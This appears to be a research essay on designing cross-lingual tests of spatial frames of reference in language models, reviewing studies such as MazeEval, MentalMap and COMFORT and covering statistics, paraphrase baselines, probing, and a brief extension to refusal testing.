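The prediction for each language should come from a particular community and task. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of eight languages a single label and lists Japanese as intrinsic, although the Japanese speakers in Majid and colleagues' comparison gave relative answers. It is safer to give the test items themselves to native speakers, as Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) did with 160 English and 160 Chinese speakers in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* In each scene, two people stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit, one of them says "Eat that plate", and the participant works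 out which fruit is left. Wang and colleagues recorded the distribution of answers and didn't treat any answer as correct. When the person opposite was speaking, about two thirds of the English speakers took that person's viewpoint and a third kept their own. A model that always gave the majority answer would look typical but wouldn't reflect the third of speakers who kept their own viewpoint.

Next, the researcher checks that the model understands the spatial words, using simple scenes with one right answer. Questions should come in opposite pairs, because models tend to say yes. Lee and colleagues asked both whether an object was to the left and whether it was to the right, and measured how far the two answers were from complementary. Without a comprehension check, weak comprehension can be mistaken for linguistic relativity. For example, *MazeEval* (2025) reports that the largest maze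 most models could solve was three or four sizes smaller in Icelandic than in English, and attributes this mainly to the shortage of Icelandic training text.

Translating English items is quick, but it can make a model look better or worse in other languages than it is. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares results on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models scored 2.0 to 8.7 points lower than in English in the four languages with human translations, but at most 1.5 points lower in the nine with translations by a language model. This is probably because machine translations stay close to the English, which makes them easier for the models. However, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that translation errors lowered accuracy, even after accounting for faults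 in the English original and for whether the model could answer the item in English.

Translation is especially risky for spatial conventions, such as how people say where a cup is, because these are a kind of local knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares translated tests with native ones in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and finds that translated tests are good substitutes on material that schools teach everywhere but poor ones on local knowledge.

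The researcher should therefore start from a scene, given as a list of positions and bearings, rather than from an English sentence. Native speakers of each language then describe the scene as they would to a neighbour. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their items separately in English, Chinese and Arabic, keeping only the underlying problem the same. Pan and colleagues translated their items but told native-speaking checkers to rewrite anything unnatural. They also added a version in structured text, a bare list of objects and relations. If a model also fails on this version, its difficulty is probably with spatial reasoning rather than language.

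### One item, worked through

Here is a possible English version of the animals task:

"You are at a table, facing north. Three toy animals stand in a row, all heading to your right, which is east. You turn around to a second table, so you now face south. You set the animals up again, just the same. Which way are they heading?"

The relative answer is west, because west is on the right of someone facing south. The absolute answer is east. North and south fit neither frame, so they count as errors, and a high error rate suggests guessing.

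Asking for a compass direction encourages an answer in the absolute frame, and asking for left or right encourages one in the relative frame, so half the items should use each format. In the left-right format, the relative answer is "right" and the absolute answer is "left". The description should also alternate between "to your right, which is east" and "east, which is to your right", and the starting direction should vary, because otherwise a preference for the word "east" could be mistaken for a preference for a frame.

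Suppose a viewer facing north sees the animals head right, towards a jug at the east end of the first table. If the second table also has a jug at its east end, a half-turn can't separate "towards the jug" from "east". If the viewer instead makes a quarter-turn to face east, and the jug is at the north end of the second table, the animals should head north for "towards the jug", east for "east" and south for "right".

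| What the model keeps the same | Turn to face south, jug at the east end | Turn to face east, jug at the north end |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the viewer's body (relative) | west | south |
| Compass direction (absolute) | east | east |
| Heading towards the jug (intrinsic) | east | north |

Every scene should also have a version without a jug. If adding the jug shifts the answers by 30 points and changing the language shifts them by five, the language effect is small by comparison.

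"Just the same" is ambiguous, so these items measure which frame the model prefers. To measure whether the model can use a given frame, the researcher adds "so that they head in the same compass direction" or "so that they head to the same side of your body", which gives each question one right answer. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025), an English-only test, also separates ambiguous sentences from clear ones. For the ambiguous ones, it accepts an answer that is right in either frame. It then reports how often the model chose each frame, leaving out sentences for which both frames give the same answer.

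The ability items come first because if a model can't keep a compass direction constant in Tamil when told to, its answers to ambiguous questions in Tamil are poor evidence of what it prefers. Models may often fail this way, since changes of viewpoint are hard. In Pan and colleagues' test, every model was less than half as accurate when reasoning about a viewpoint as it was on simple facts, and native speakers scored zero on the same written items, so short scenes with one turn are safer.

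### Separating input, reasoning and output language

A model asked a question in Tamil may not reason in Tamil. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tested five open models and found that they reasoned mostly in English whatever the input language, though they tended to give their final answers in the input language. With such models, a test that compares English and Tamil questions would mostly compare two sets of English reasoning.

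Using two languages in three places gives eight combinations. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested four of them, pairing each input language with each reasoning language, on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. To measure the effect of reasoning language, they kept the dilemma in one language, changed the reasoning language, and took the absolute difference in how often the model judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then averaged the differences for the two input languages. Across nine models and 847 dilemmas from Reddit, changing the reasoning language shifted that rate by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the input language shifted it by 3.5.

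For most models, changing the input language reversed at least as many answers as changing the reasoning language did, even though reasoning language had twice the effect on the overall share of absolute answers. Input language probably reversed answers in both directions, so many of the changes cancelled out, while reasoning language shifted them more consistently in one direction. A spatial test should therefore report both the change in the share of absolute answers and the share of scenes on which the answer changed.

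An instruction is not enough to control the reasoning language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns that models may ignore it and reason in their default language, typically English. Two of the 13 models Li and colleagues chose could not produce Chinese reasoning at all, and when they asked for English reasoning about Chinese dilemmas, compliance ranged from 0% to 97%. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) describes a stronger method, in which the researcher puts the general instructions in the intended reasoning language, keeps the problem in the input language, and writes the first words of the model's reasoning. Output language needs its own instruction, so *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol, treats it as a separate intervention.

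Afterwards, the researcher checks which language the model used. It is better to report the results both with and without the answers that broke the rule, because the scenes left after discarding those answers may be the easier ones.

The wording of the instruction matters too. Li and colleagues told models, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns an identity as well as a language. When they told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

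### Separating language from culture

Tamil text also reflects the names, places and habits of the people who wrote it. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) finds that the language of a question changes the cultural context a model draws on. If a model gives more absolute answers in Tamil, the cause may be the Tamil language or an association with life in rural South India that an English description would also evoke.

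Varying the prompt's language and the user's stated country independently can separate their effects. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, in English or in the main language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". The cleanest comparison keeps that sentence and changes only the language. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist advice, using the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.14 points towards individualism, with no significant effect on GPT-5.4. Averaging the three models would have made language appear to have almost no effect. The stated country appeared to matter more, but that result is less secure because the English baseline with no stated country came only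 from the United States.

Each item in the spatial test runs in English and in Tamil. In each language, the user is a Tamil speaker from a particular village, an English speaker from Philadelphia, or someone who gives no background. If the village raises the share of absolute answers equally in both languages, and Tamil text alone does not, the effect is cultural. If Tamil text raises the share even for the user from Philadelphia, language accounts for part of the effect. The village has to be in a community that prefers absolute terms, since Tamil-speaking communities differ in which terms they prefer.

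The prompt should present the background as a fact about the user. Asking "How would a Tamil villager arrange them?" instead tests what the model knows about Tamil villagers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which crossed four societies with four languages, used separate prompts for such questions. Its main prompt asked the model to predict the average answer of survey participants, and another asked it directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a given society.

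The scene should give as few cultural cues as possible, for example by using toy animals on a plain table. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) finds that translating texts and masking the names in them makes different source languages harder to tell apart, so names and wording account for part of what looks like cultural difference. A familiar setting can also affect accuracy. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models about everyday life in several countries. On average the models did 8.8 points better on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points better on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. A scene set in a Chennai kitchen might therefore be easier in Tamil for reasons unrelated to space.

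### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher tests 200 scenes in each language, with one answer per scene. All the figures in this example are invented. One model gives absolute answers to 10% of the English scenes and 14% of the Tamil ones. Another gives 10% and 45%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample of scenes to another, is

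SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For 10% and 14%, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86)/200], or about 3.2 percentage points. The four-point difference is about 1.2 standard errors, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. For 10% and 45%, the standard error is about 4.1 points, so the 35-point difference is about 8.5 standard errors and chance is not a plausible explanation.

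The first result doesn't show that the model behaves the same in both languages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so a real difference of eight points could easily have gone undetected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends stating such a limit whenever a test finds no change. Detecting a true difference of four points four times out of five would take about 1,030 scenes in each language.

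The test needs fewer scenes if both languages use the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one score from the other question by question. This cancels the variation that both scores share because some questions are harder than others. If the scores in the two languages had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the first example would fall from 3.2 to 2.3 points. The difference would still be only 1.7 standard errors, but about 520 scenes would be enough.

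The same correlation makes the standard error too small if a researcher treats related answers as independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that treating these as 2,500 independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points for a model's overall score, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62 points.

Rewordings of a scene and repeated runs form groups in the same way. If the 200 answers in each language came from 40 scenes with five wordings each, and all five wordings of a scene always produced the same answer, the researcher would have only 40 independent observations. The standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large, and the difference between 10% and 45% would fall from 8.5 standard errors to 3.8. Running each item a hundred more times would not help much, because there would still be only 40 scenes.

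A mixed-effects model can analyse more than two conditions together by giving each group of related items its own starting level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this assumes the answers are equally correlated within every group, and suggests checking the result against Miller's calculation. Small pilot studies need more care because, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows, standard confidence intervals fail on small samples of grouped questions. Of the methods it compared on such data, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was reliable across sample sizes.

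### The paraphrase baseline

Even when a difference between languages is too large to be chance, it may come from the wording of the questions rather than the language. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that, with random sampling turned off, rewording changed whether the answer was right for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. Prompts can also affect which frame of reference a model uses. On one kind of ambiguous English sentence in FoREST, GPT-4o chose the relative reading between 26% and 84% of the time, depending on which of four ways it was prompted.

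The paraphrase baseline is how much a model's answers vary across rewordings and repeated runs within one language. To measure it, native speakers write several versions of each scene in each language, and the model answers each version several times. The researcher then works out how often two English answers to the same scene disagree, how often two Tamil answers disagree, and how often an English answer disagrees with a Tamil one.

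Let p be the probability that the model gives an absolute answer to a scene in English, and q the probability in Tamil. If the answers are independent and every answer is either relative or absolute, two English answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two Tamil answers with probability 2q(1 − q), and an English and a Tamil answer with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-language probabilities from the between-language probability leaves (p − q)², which is zero when language makes no difference. For example, a model that chooses at random in both languages gives different answers in English and Tamil half the time, but this is not a language effect, because two answers in the same language disagree just as often.

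Kaplan's method for detecting changes in a model after further training uses six rewordings of most questions and treats each question, rather than each rewording, as the unit of analysis. It also includes two checks worth copying. The first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero. In the spatial test, this means comparing one set of English wordings with another. The second introduces a change of known size. For example, a researcher could explicitly tell the model to use compass directions in one item in ten and check whether the measured share of absolute answers rises by about the expected amount.

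Each language needs its own baseline because answers vary more from run to run in lower-resource languages, as *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* notes. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question in each language on two knowledge tests. They estimate that for 90% to 95% of the questions, answers in the second language were more scattered than in the first but centred on the same answer.

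When a model chooses between two frames, scatter like this pulls the result towards 50%. A model that gives 10% absolute answers in English and 45% in Tamil may simply be less certain in Tamil. The difference of 8.5 standard errors is evidence that the model answers differently in the two languages, but not that it prefers the absolute frame in Tamil. Better evidence of that would be a share of absolute answers in Tamil well above half, or a set of scenes on which the model gives the absolute answer in every Tamil wording and the relative one in every English wording.

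Setting the temperature (the randomness of sampling) to zero hides this scatter without making the answers more accurate. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded; the right answer is 1992. The model answered 1986 every time at zero temperature, while its answers at the default setting averaged 1991.7 with a spread of about eight years. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

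### Testing inside the network

The internal half of the test starts with a description that implies a compass direction without stating it, such as "You face south. The animals head to your right." The animals are heading west. If a probe can read "west" from the network's activity at the end of the description, before any question, the model has already computed the direction. The closest match to the human memory results would be if the direction were easier to read when the same description is in Tamil.

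The item also meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that no equally simple function can compute the answer directly from the input. The test has to vary both the direction the viewer faces and the side the animals head towards, so that no weighted sum of those two words gives the right compass direction in every case.

To test whether the two languages share this information, the researcher trains the probe on English descriptions and tests it on Tamil descriptions of different scenes, then does the reverse. The researcher compares the English probe's accuracy on Tamil with that of a probe trained and tested in Tamil. Suppose the Tamil probe is right 85% of the time, the English probe is right on 70% of the Tamil scenes, and guessing would give 25%. The English probe then keeps (70 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 75%, of the Tamil probe's advantage over chance. If the English probe fails completely,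 the researcher should subtract each language's average activity and repeat the test, because the two languages may use the same representation shifted by a constant.

Separate probes for each language can't show whether the languages share one spatial representation, because the same information can appear at the same depth in different forms. An and colleagues trained such probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that the relative positions of objects were easiest to read at nearly the same layer in each language (19 in English and Chinese, 20 in Arabic). But the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the answers overlapped little between languages.

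The next step is activation patching. The researcher runs an English scene in which the animals head east and a Tamil scene in which they head west, then copies middle-layer activity at the end of the English description into the Tamil run. If the languages share the representation, the model should now answer "east" in Tamil. Copying from another Tamil scene shows the largest effect to expect. Copying from an English scene in which the animals also head west should not change the answer. If it does, the patch is disrupting the network in some other way. When An and colleagues patched activity in a task about following movements, the effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers, so researchers should try several depths.

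These tests are useful only if the model can do the task. On questions about which way someone faces after a series of turns, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 26% to 28% of the time, close to guessing, and the probes recovered almost nothing. The internal tests should therefore use an open model that has already passed the explicit items in both languages.

### What each pattern of results would mean

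The table assumes that the model has passed the explicit items and that probes and patches work within each language. If either condition fails, the results don't support any of the four possibilities.

| Answers to ambiguous items | Probes and patches between languages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Each language matches its own speakers | Both work in both directions | One shared world model, with conventions applied close to the input or output |
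| Every language matches English speakers | Both work in both directions | A shared world model that runs through English |
| Each language matches its own speakers | Both fail in both directions | Several partly separate world models |
| No difference beyond the paraphrase baseline | Both fail in both directions | Partly separate world models that produce the same behaviour |
| Differences for some relations or languages only | Work for some and fail for others | Sharing that varies |
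| Any pattern | Probes work but patches fail | Undecided: the languages have information in common, but the answers may not depend on it |

Behaviour alone can't distinguish the first row from the third. The second row is also less certain than it looks, because a language-neutral world model could pick up English patterns simply because so much of its training text is English. A distinction that English lacks can again help here. For example, Japanese and Spanish both have three-way systems of words for "this" and "that", so the researcher can copy activity from a Japanese run into a Spanish one and check whether the distinction is preserved.

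As with edited facts, a failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong word.

### Extending the test to safety

The same design can test refusals. Native speakers write requests for the same harmful help in each language, along with harmless requests that use similar words. Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything in Tamil would look safer in Tamil. The researcher uses the same models and languages as in the spatial test, measures a new paraphrase baseline, and again varies input and reasoning language separately. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a refusal.

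*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) applies part of this design to a military decision. It combines English and Japanese prompts with English and Japanese reasoning, and runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one scenario 30 times in each of the four combinations. These runs give a fair picture of how the model behaves in that scenario, but the result could be different in another.

The researcher can then test whether languages whose representations are further from those of English also differ more from English in their refusal rates. For the spatial items, distance can be the share of the probe's advantage lost between languages, which is 25% in the invented example above. A second probe, trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, gives a distance for harm. The behavioural difference is the gap in refusal rates between English and the other language, after allowing for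 the paraphrase baseline.

Comparing whole languages is a weak test. With eight languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the amount of training text could explain even a significant one, since a language with little text may have both unusual representations and poor safety training. Comparing requests within one language is better. If refusals in Swahili fail mainly on the requests that the English harm probe also misclassifies in Swahili, the amount of Swahili text can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same for every request. The spatial distance is a useful control. If it predicts the refusal gap between languages as well as the harm distance does, both probably measure how well the model handles each language in general. To test for a cause, the researcher can copy activations from the English run of a harmful request into the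 Swahili run and see whether the model then refuses.

The researcher should test reasoning models with reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. As the harmful share rose, readings of the model's internal state changed steadily, and so did its answers when reasoning was off. When reasoning was on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Reasoning could hide a difference between languages in the same way.

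A change in how a model describes space would not by itself show that the model is less safe in Tamil. If it uses absolute directions in Tamil, such as north or south, it may have correctly learned how some Tamil speakers talk. It would have learned this mostly in pretraining, whereas refusals come largely from post-training, so one can differ between languages without the other.

Even closely related abilities don't always shift together. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that models put more objects in a landscape when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9 on average), but that prompt language did not produce the expected cultural difference in spatial framing or word grouping. An and colleagues found that only 12% to 18% of the relevant features overlapped between their three kinds of spatial task. If following directions and working out relative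 positions share so few features, there is no good reason to treat either as a measure of refusal. So a model could pass every spatial test identically in English and Tamil and still refuse a request for poison in one language but answer it in the other.

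## What spatial tests of models have found

A model can differ between two languages in three easily confused ways. It may solve fewer spatial problems in Icelandic than in English, which is a difference in ability. It may be equally capable in both languages but treat "in front of the ball" as the near side in one and the far side in the other, which is a difference in preferred frame or convention. Or it may give the same answers in both languages while using different internal activity, which is a difference in internal route.

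A low score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these. A model that correctly applied the Hausa convention in Hausa would score badly on a test that marked its answers by the English one, so interpreting a score requires knowing what the test could measure.

| Test | Languages | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *MazeEval* | English, Icelandic | Ability |
| MentalMap, by Pan and colleagues | Eight | Ability |
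| COMFORT, by Lee and colleagues | 109 | Preferred frame and convention |
| Three spatial tasks, by An and colleagues | English, Chinese, Arabic | Ability and internal route |

None of the four studies covers the frontier models of late 2026. COMFORT's results across languages all come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the models in *MazeEval* date from mid-2025 or earlier. The scores are best treated as a record of older models, but the problems of interpretation apply to newer models too.

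### Solving fewer problems in some languages

The maze task fixes the frame of reference. At each step the model receives its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the wall in each compass direction and a list of the cells it has already visited. It then calls a function to move north, south, east or west. The Icelandic version translates the instructions and direction words but uses the same mazes, five at each size from 5×5 to 15×15. The table gives the largest size at which each model solved at least one maze.

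| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 or more | 15 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

*MazeEval* describes a drop of three to four maze sizes as typical, but only three of the eight models show one. The advantage of English is statistically significant across all models together (p < 0.001), but not for any single model after correcting for eight comparisons. The smallest p-value, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 0.008, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The pooled result probably looks more certain than it is, because every model attempted the same five mazes at each size.

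In every failure, the model kept returning to the same cell until it reached the limit of ten visits, even though its prompt listed every cell it had been to. When models reached the goal, their routes were about equally efficient in both languages.

The strongest model, o3, shows no gap between the two languages. In further trials, it solved a 30×30 maze in both languages and failed a 40×40 maze in both. Its performance could still differ between languages on mazes of intermediate size, but having less Icelandic training text evidently doesn't prevent a model from navigating well in Icelandic.

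*MazeEval* concludes that spatial reasoning in language models comes from linguistic patterns and not from a language-independent mechanism. The results don't require this conclusion, because a model with a single spatial mechanism would also do worse in Icelandic if it understood the Icelandic instructions less well. One way to separate the two explanations is to set the same problem with hardly any natural language, as the structured-text version of MentalMap does.

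Pan and colleagues built MentalMap from 100 computer-generated houses. A model reads a description of the rooms and objects in a house, then answers questions at six levels. Questions at the lowest level cover simple facts about objects. Those at the fourth cover viewpoints, such as what lies on someone's left after they turn, or which compass direction corresponds to "on my left". At the two highest levels, the model must keep track of changes and write out the whole scene as a graph of objects and the things that contain them. The full set has more than 47,000 questions. Pan and colleagues tested thirteen models, but not every model at every level.

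The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show the general pattern.

| Version | Simple facts | Viewpoint questions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured text | 94.7% | 22.0% |
| English | 89.2% | 26.4% |
| Japanese | 89.2% | 23.1% |
| Chinese | 84.0% | 27.8% |
| Korean | 72.4% | 20.7% |
| Thai | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Spanish | 67.2% | 15.9% |
| German | 54.5% | 16.8% |
| Arabic | 45.5% | 23.1% |

How well the model answers questions about simple facts depends heavily on the language, but language makes little difference to the viewpoint questions. The viewpoint questions are also no easier in structured text than in English. So the model has two separate difficulties: it understands descriptions less well in some languages, and it is bad at changing viewpoint in any language or format.

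Some of the difference in accuracy between languages may come from the test itself. Far more text is available online in German than in Thai, yet DeepSeek scored 16 points lower on simple facts in German than in Thai. Four of the five open models with seven to ten billion parameters also did worse in German, mostly by smaller margins. The amount of training text can't explain this, so the translated questions or the rules for recognising a correct answer are likelier causes.

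A drop in scores from simple facts to viewpoint questions is very common, and it appears in models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues call the drop universal. They count a model as showing it in a language if the viewpoint score is less than half the score on simple facts, and they exclude cases where the model gets 40% or less of the simple facts right. By that definition, their figures contain three exceptions: Llama 3.1 8B in Korean (41.4% to 29.4%), Gemma 2 9B in German (42.4% to 25.9%) and, narrowly, DeepSeek in Arabic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have no scores for simple facts, so their drop can't be calculated.

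It is less certain how far the drop reflects spatial ability, because two of the tasks behind the viewpoint score give odd results. One is a yes/no check on the result of a rotation. SmolLM2, a very small model, got 100% of these right in Arabic and Thai and between 0% and 2% in the other six languages. The likely explanation is that it gave one fixed answer in each language and that the correct answer was nearly always the same. Without this task, the average viewpoint score is three points lower, and the drop still appears in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

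The other task gives a direction from someone's viewpoint and asks for the matching compass direction. Falcon3-10B got 41.1% right in English and exactly 0% in each of the other seven languages. Guessing would get some answers right, so the zeros suggest that the model answered in a form that the scoring did not accept.

Prompting also affects scores. When Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek to think step by step in English, its score on viewpoint questions rose from 10.2% to 42.7%. The same request lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15.6 points. The researchers left models that reason at length by default to future work, though the drop is most likely to have shrunk for those models.

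### The people who scored zero

Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to native speakers, at least three for each language. Participants read the description on a screen and typed an answer, without taking notes or drawing. They scored between 35% and 45% on questions about changes in the scene, depending on the language, and 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are hard because a long text description overloads working memory, in people as in models, whatever the language.

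People plausibly find these questions very hard without a pencil, but little more can be concluded from the zero scores. The sample deliberately favoured harder questions, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Participants also did not answer the simple-fact questions, so their results can't be checked for the drop from facts to viewpoints seen in the models. And when every group scores zero, the test can't show whether the groups differ.

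A score of exactly zero in eight languages suggests a fault in the questions or the scoring, unless hardly anyone received a yes/no question. The viewpoint questions that participants skipped all asked them to convert between a person's viewpoint and compass directions, which implies that they answered any yes/no questions they received. People who guess get about half of those right.

### Following the English convention in Tamil and Hausa

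MazeEval and MentalMap mark each answer as right or wrong, so neither can show which frame a model tends to use. Lee and colleagues designed COMFORT to test this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model is given a computer-drawn scene and answers a yes/no question such as "Is the red ball in front of the blue ball?" The researchers then work out which convention best fits the answers.

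They start from the probability that the model gives to "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together. Models tend to favour "yes", so the probabilities are rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest in the set to 1 for the highest. Each convention also implies an ideal value for every position of the red ball,

λ(θ) = (1 + cos θ)/2,

where θ is the angle between the ball's actual position and the position that the convention calls "in front". The ideal value is 1 when the ball is exactly in front, 0.5 when it is at either side and 0 when it is behind. The error is the typical distance between the model's values p and the ideal ones,

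error = 100 × √[average of (p − λ)²].

Lee and colleagues score the same answers against each convention, and the convention with the lowest error is the one the model follows. A perfect match would score 0, and random answers scored 46.3 on average.

In English, six of the nine models clearly followed the reflected convention, as English speakers do. GPT-4o's error was 27.4 for the reflected convention, 49.7 for the translated one and 55.5 for the rotated one. The other three models, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference. They often reported objects that were not in the picture, so their spatial answers mean little.

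Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o alone in 109 languages. It used the viewer's perspective in nearly all of them, though its answers in a few, such as Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, were close to random. Tamil and Hausa are the most important cases because their speakers prefer conventions that differ from the English one.

| Convention | Error in English | Error in Tamil | Error in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
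| Reflected (preferred in English) | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Rotated (preferred in Tamil) | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Translated (preferred in Hausa) | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

The English convention fits GPT-4o's answers best in all three languages, but it fits less well in Tamil and Hausa than in English. This may be because GPT-4o has picked up a little of the local convention, or because it is less reliable in these languages.

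The published figures are enough to choose between these. The reflected and rotated conventions agree about front and back, so the gap between their errors comes entirely from the questions about left and right. The reflected and translated conventions agree about left and right, so the gap between their errors comes from the questions about front and back. Each figure in the table averages four relations, two on each axis, so the gap on the axis where two conventions differ is twice the gap in the table.

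| Preference for the English convention, in points of error | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| On left and right | 43.0 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| On front and back | 35.8 | 21.4 | 24.0 |

Tamil differs from English only on left and right, but GPT-4o's measured preference for the English convention weakened by 31% on left and right and by 40% on front and back. If the model had partly learned the Tamil convention, the preference should have weakened only on left and right. Hausa differs from English only on front and back, and there the preference weakened by about a third, hardly more than the 30% on left and right. GPT-4o seems to have used the English convention in both languages but applied it less reliably, so the overall error reflects both lower ability and a continued preference for that convention.

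Less text does not always mean less reliability. The error for the reflected convention was 34.3 in Somali, slightly lower than in English.

### How firmly the evidence points to English

Lee and colleagues raise the concern that English dominates the conventions of other languages in these models. Their results fit this concern well, but the test has several relevant weaknesses.

The conventions apply to objects without a front of their own. The test in 109 languages also reports an error for the intrinsic frame, so it seems to have used objects that do have a front, such as a car, a horse or a laptop. Tamil speakers may describe a basketball beside a car differently from a red ball beside a blue one. No native speakers answered these questions, so it isn't known how far GPT-4o's answers differ from theirs on the same pictures.

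Lee and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate and checked them by translating them back into English. They began with 132 languages and dropped 23, including Telugu, Malayalam and Yoruba, because the translation failed this check or GPT-4o did not answer "yes" or "no". Translating back can catch a wrong word but not a difference in convention. For example, the Hausa for "in front of" comes back as "in front of" whichever side of the ball a Hausa speaker takes it to mean. They also used only one wording of each question per language, so they had no paraphrase baseline. A baseline matters because GPT-4o's choice of frame in FoREST varied widely with the prompt.

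COMFORT leaves out the absolute frame on the grounds that north and south are seldom ambiguous. It therefore can't detect the difference examined in the experiments with Tzeltal and Dutch speakers. Some Tamil-speaking communities prefer absolute terms, but COMFORT couldn't show whether a model had learned that preference.

Even if the finding about Tamil and Hausa is right, English text may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train multilingual vision models largely on machine-translated captions, which would carry English conventions into other languages. But they also suggest that the reflected convention is the natural way to talk about a picture on a screen. If so, a model could learn it from captions that native speakers wrote. A text-only test would help separate these explanations.

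GPT-4o's apparent preference for the English convention may partly be an inability to use any other. In English, when the question specified the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. When the question specified the viewpoint of a woman in the scene or of the reference object, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other models did no better. A model that can't answer from another viewpoint when told to in English is unlikely to adopt a different convention in Hausa without being told. A researcher could test this by explaining the Hausa convention to the model, in English and in Hausa, and checking whether it can follow it.

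Native language does not fix people's conventions either. Hausa speakers sometimes accept the English reading of "in front of", though they generally favour the other. Lee and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Bohnemeyer and colleagues that speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used the reflected convention more in their own language. A model trained mostly on English is in a somewhat similar position. But a Hausa speaker who uses the English reading knows that it may confuse other Hausa speakers, and nothing in COMFORT suggests that GPT-4o took that risk into account.

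### Why one label per language doesn't work

Pan and colleagues chose their eight languages partly to cover all the frames of reference. They label English, Spanish and German as relative; Chinese, Japanese and Korean as intrinsic; Arabic as absolute; and Thai as mixed. They cite general work on frames of reference but no evidence for the individual labels, and the label for Japanese conflicts with the results of the rotation tasks.

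A label might still be right for one kind of task and wrong for another, since people who describe a cup as "in front of the toaster" may remember its position relative to themselves. A more serious problem with using these labels to explain results is that they overlap with script. The three relative languages are the three that use the Latin alphabet, the three intrinsic ones are the East Asian languages, and Arabic and Thai each have their own script and label. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the frame, the script or the training data, and we can't determine which from these eight languages alone. When Pan and colleagues grouped the languages by how models performed in them, they got the same groups, except that Arabic and Thai were together, and interpreted them as an effect of script.

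One of their tasks allows a rough check on the labels. If Arabic favoured compass directions and models had learned this, they should do best in Arabic when converting a viewer's direction into a compass direction. GPT-4o got 43.5% of these questions right in Arabic, compared with 51.9% in Chinese and 45.4% in English. The scores also vary more within a label than between labels, from 10.2% in German to 45.4% in English among the relative languages and from 21.3% in Japanese to 51.9% in Chinese among the intrinsic ones. The labels don't predict the scores on this task, although its scoring problems mean that it isn't a strong test.

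### Looking for different internal routes

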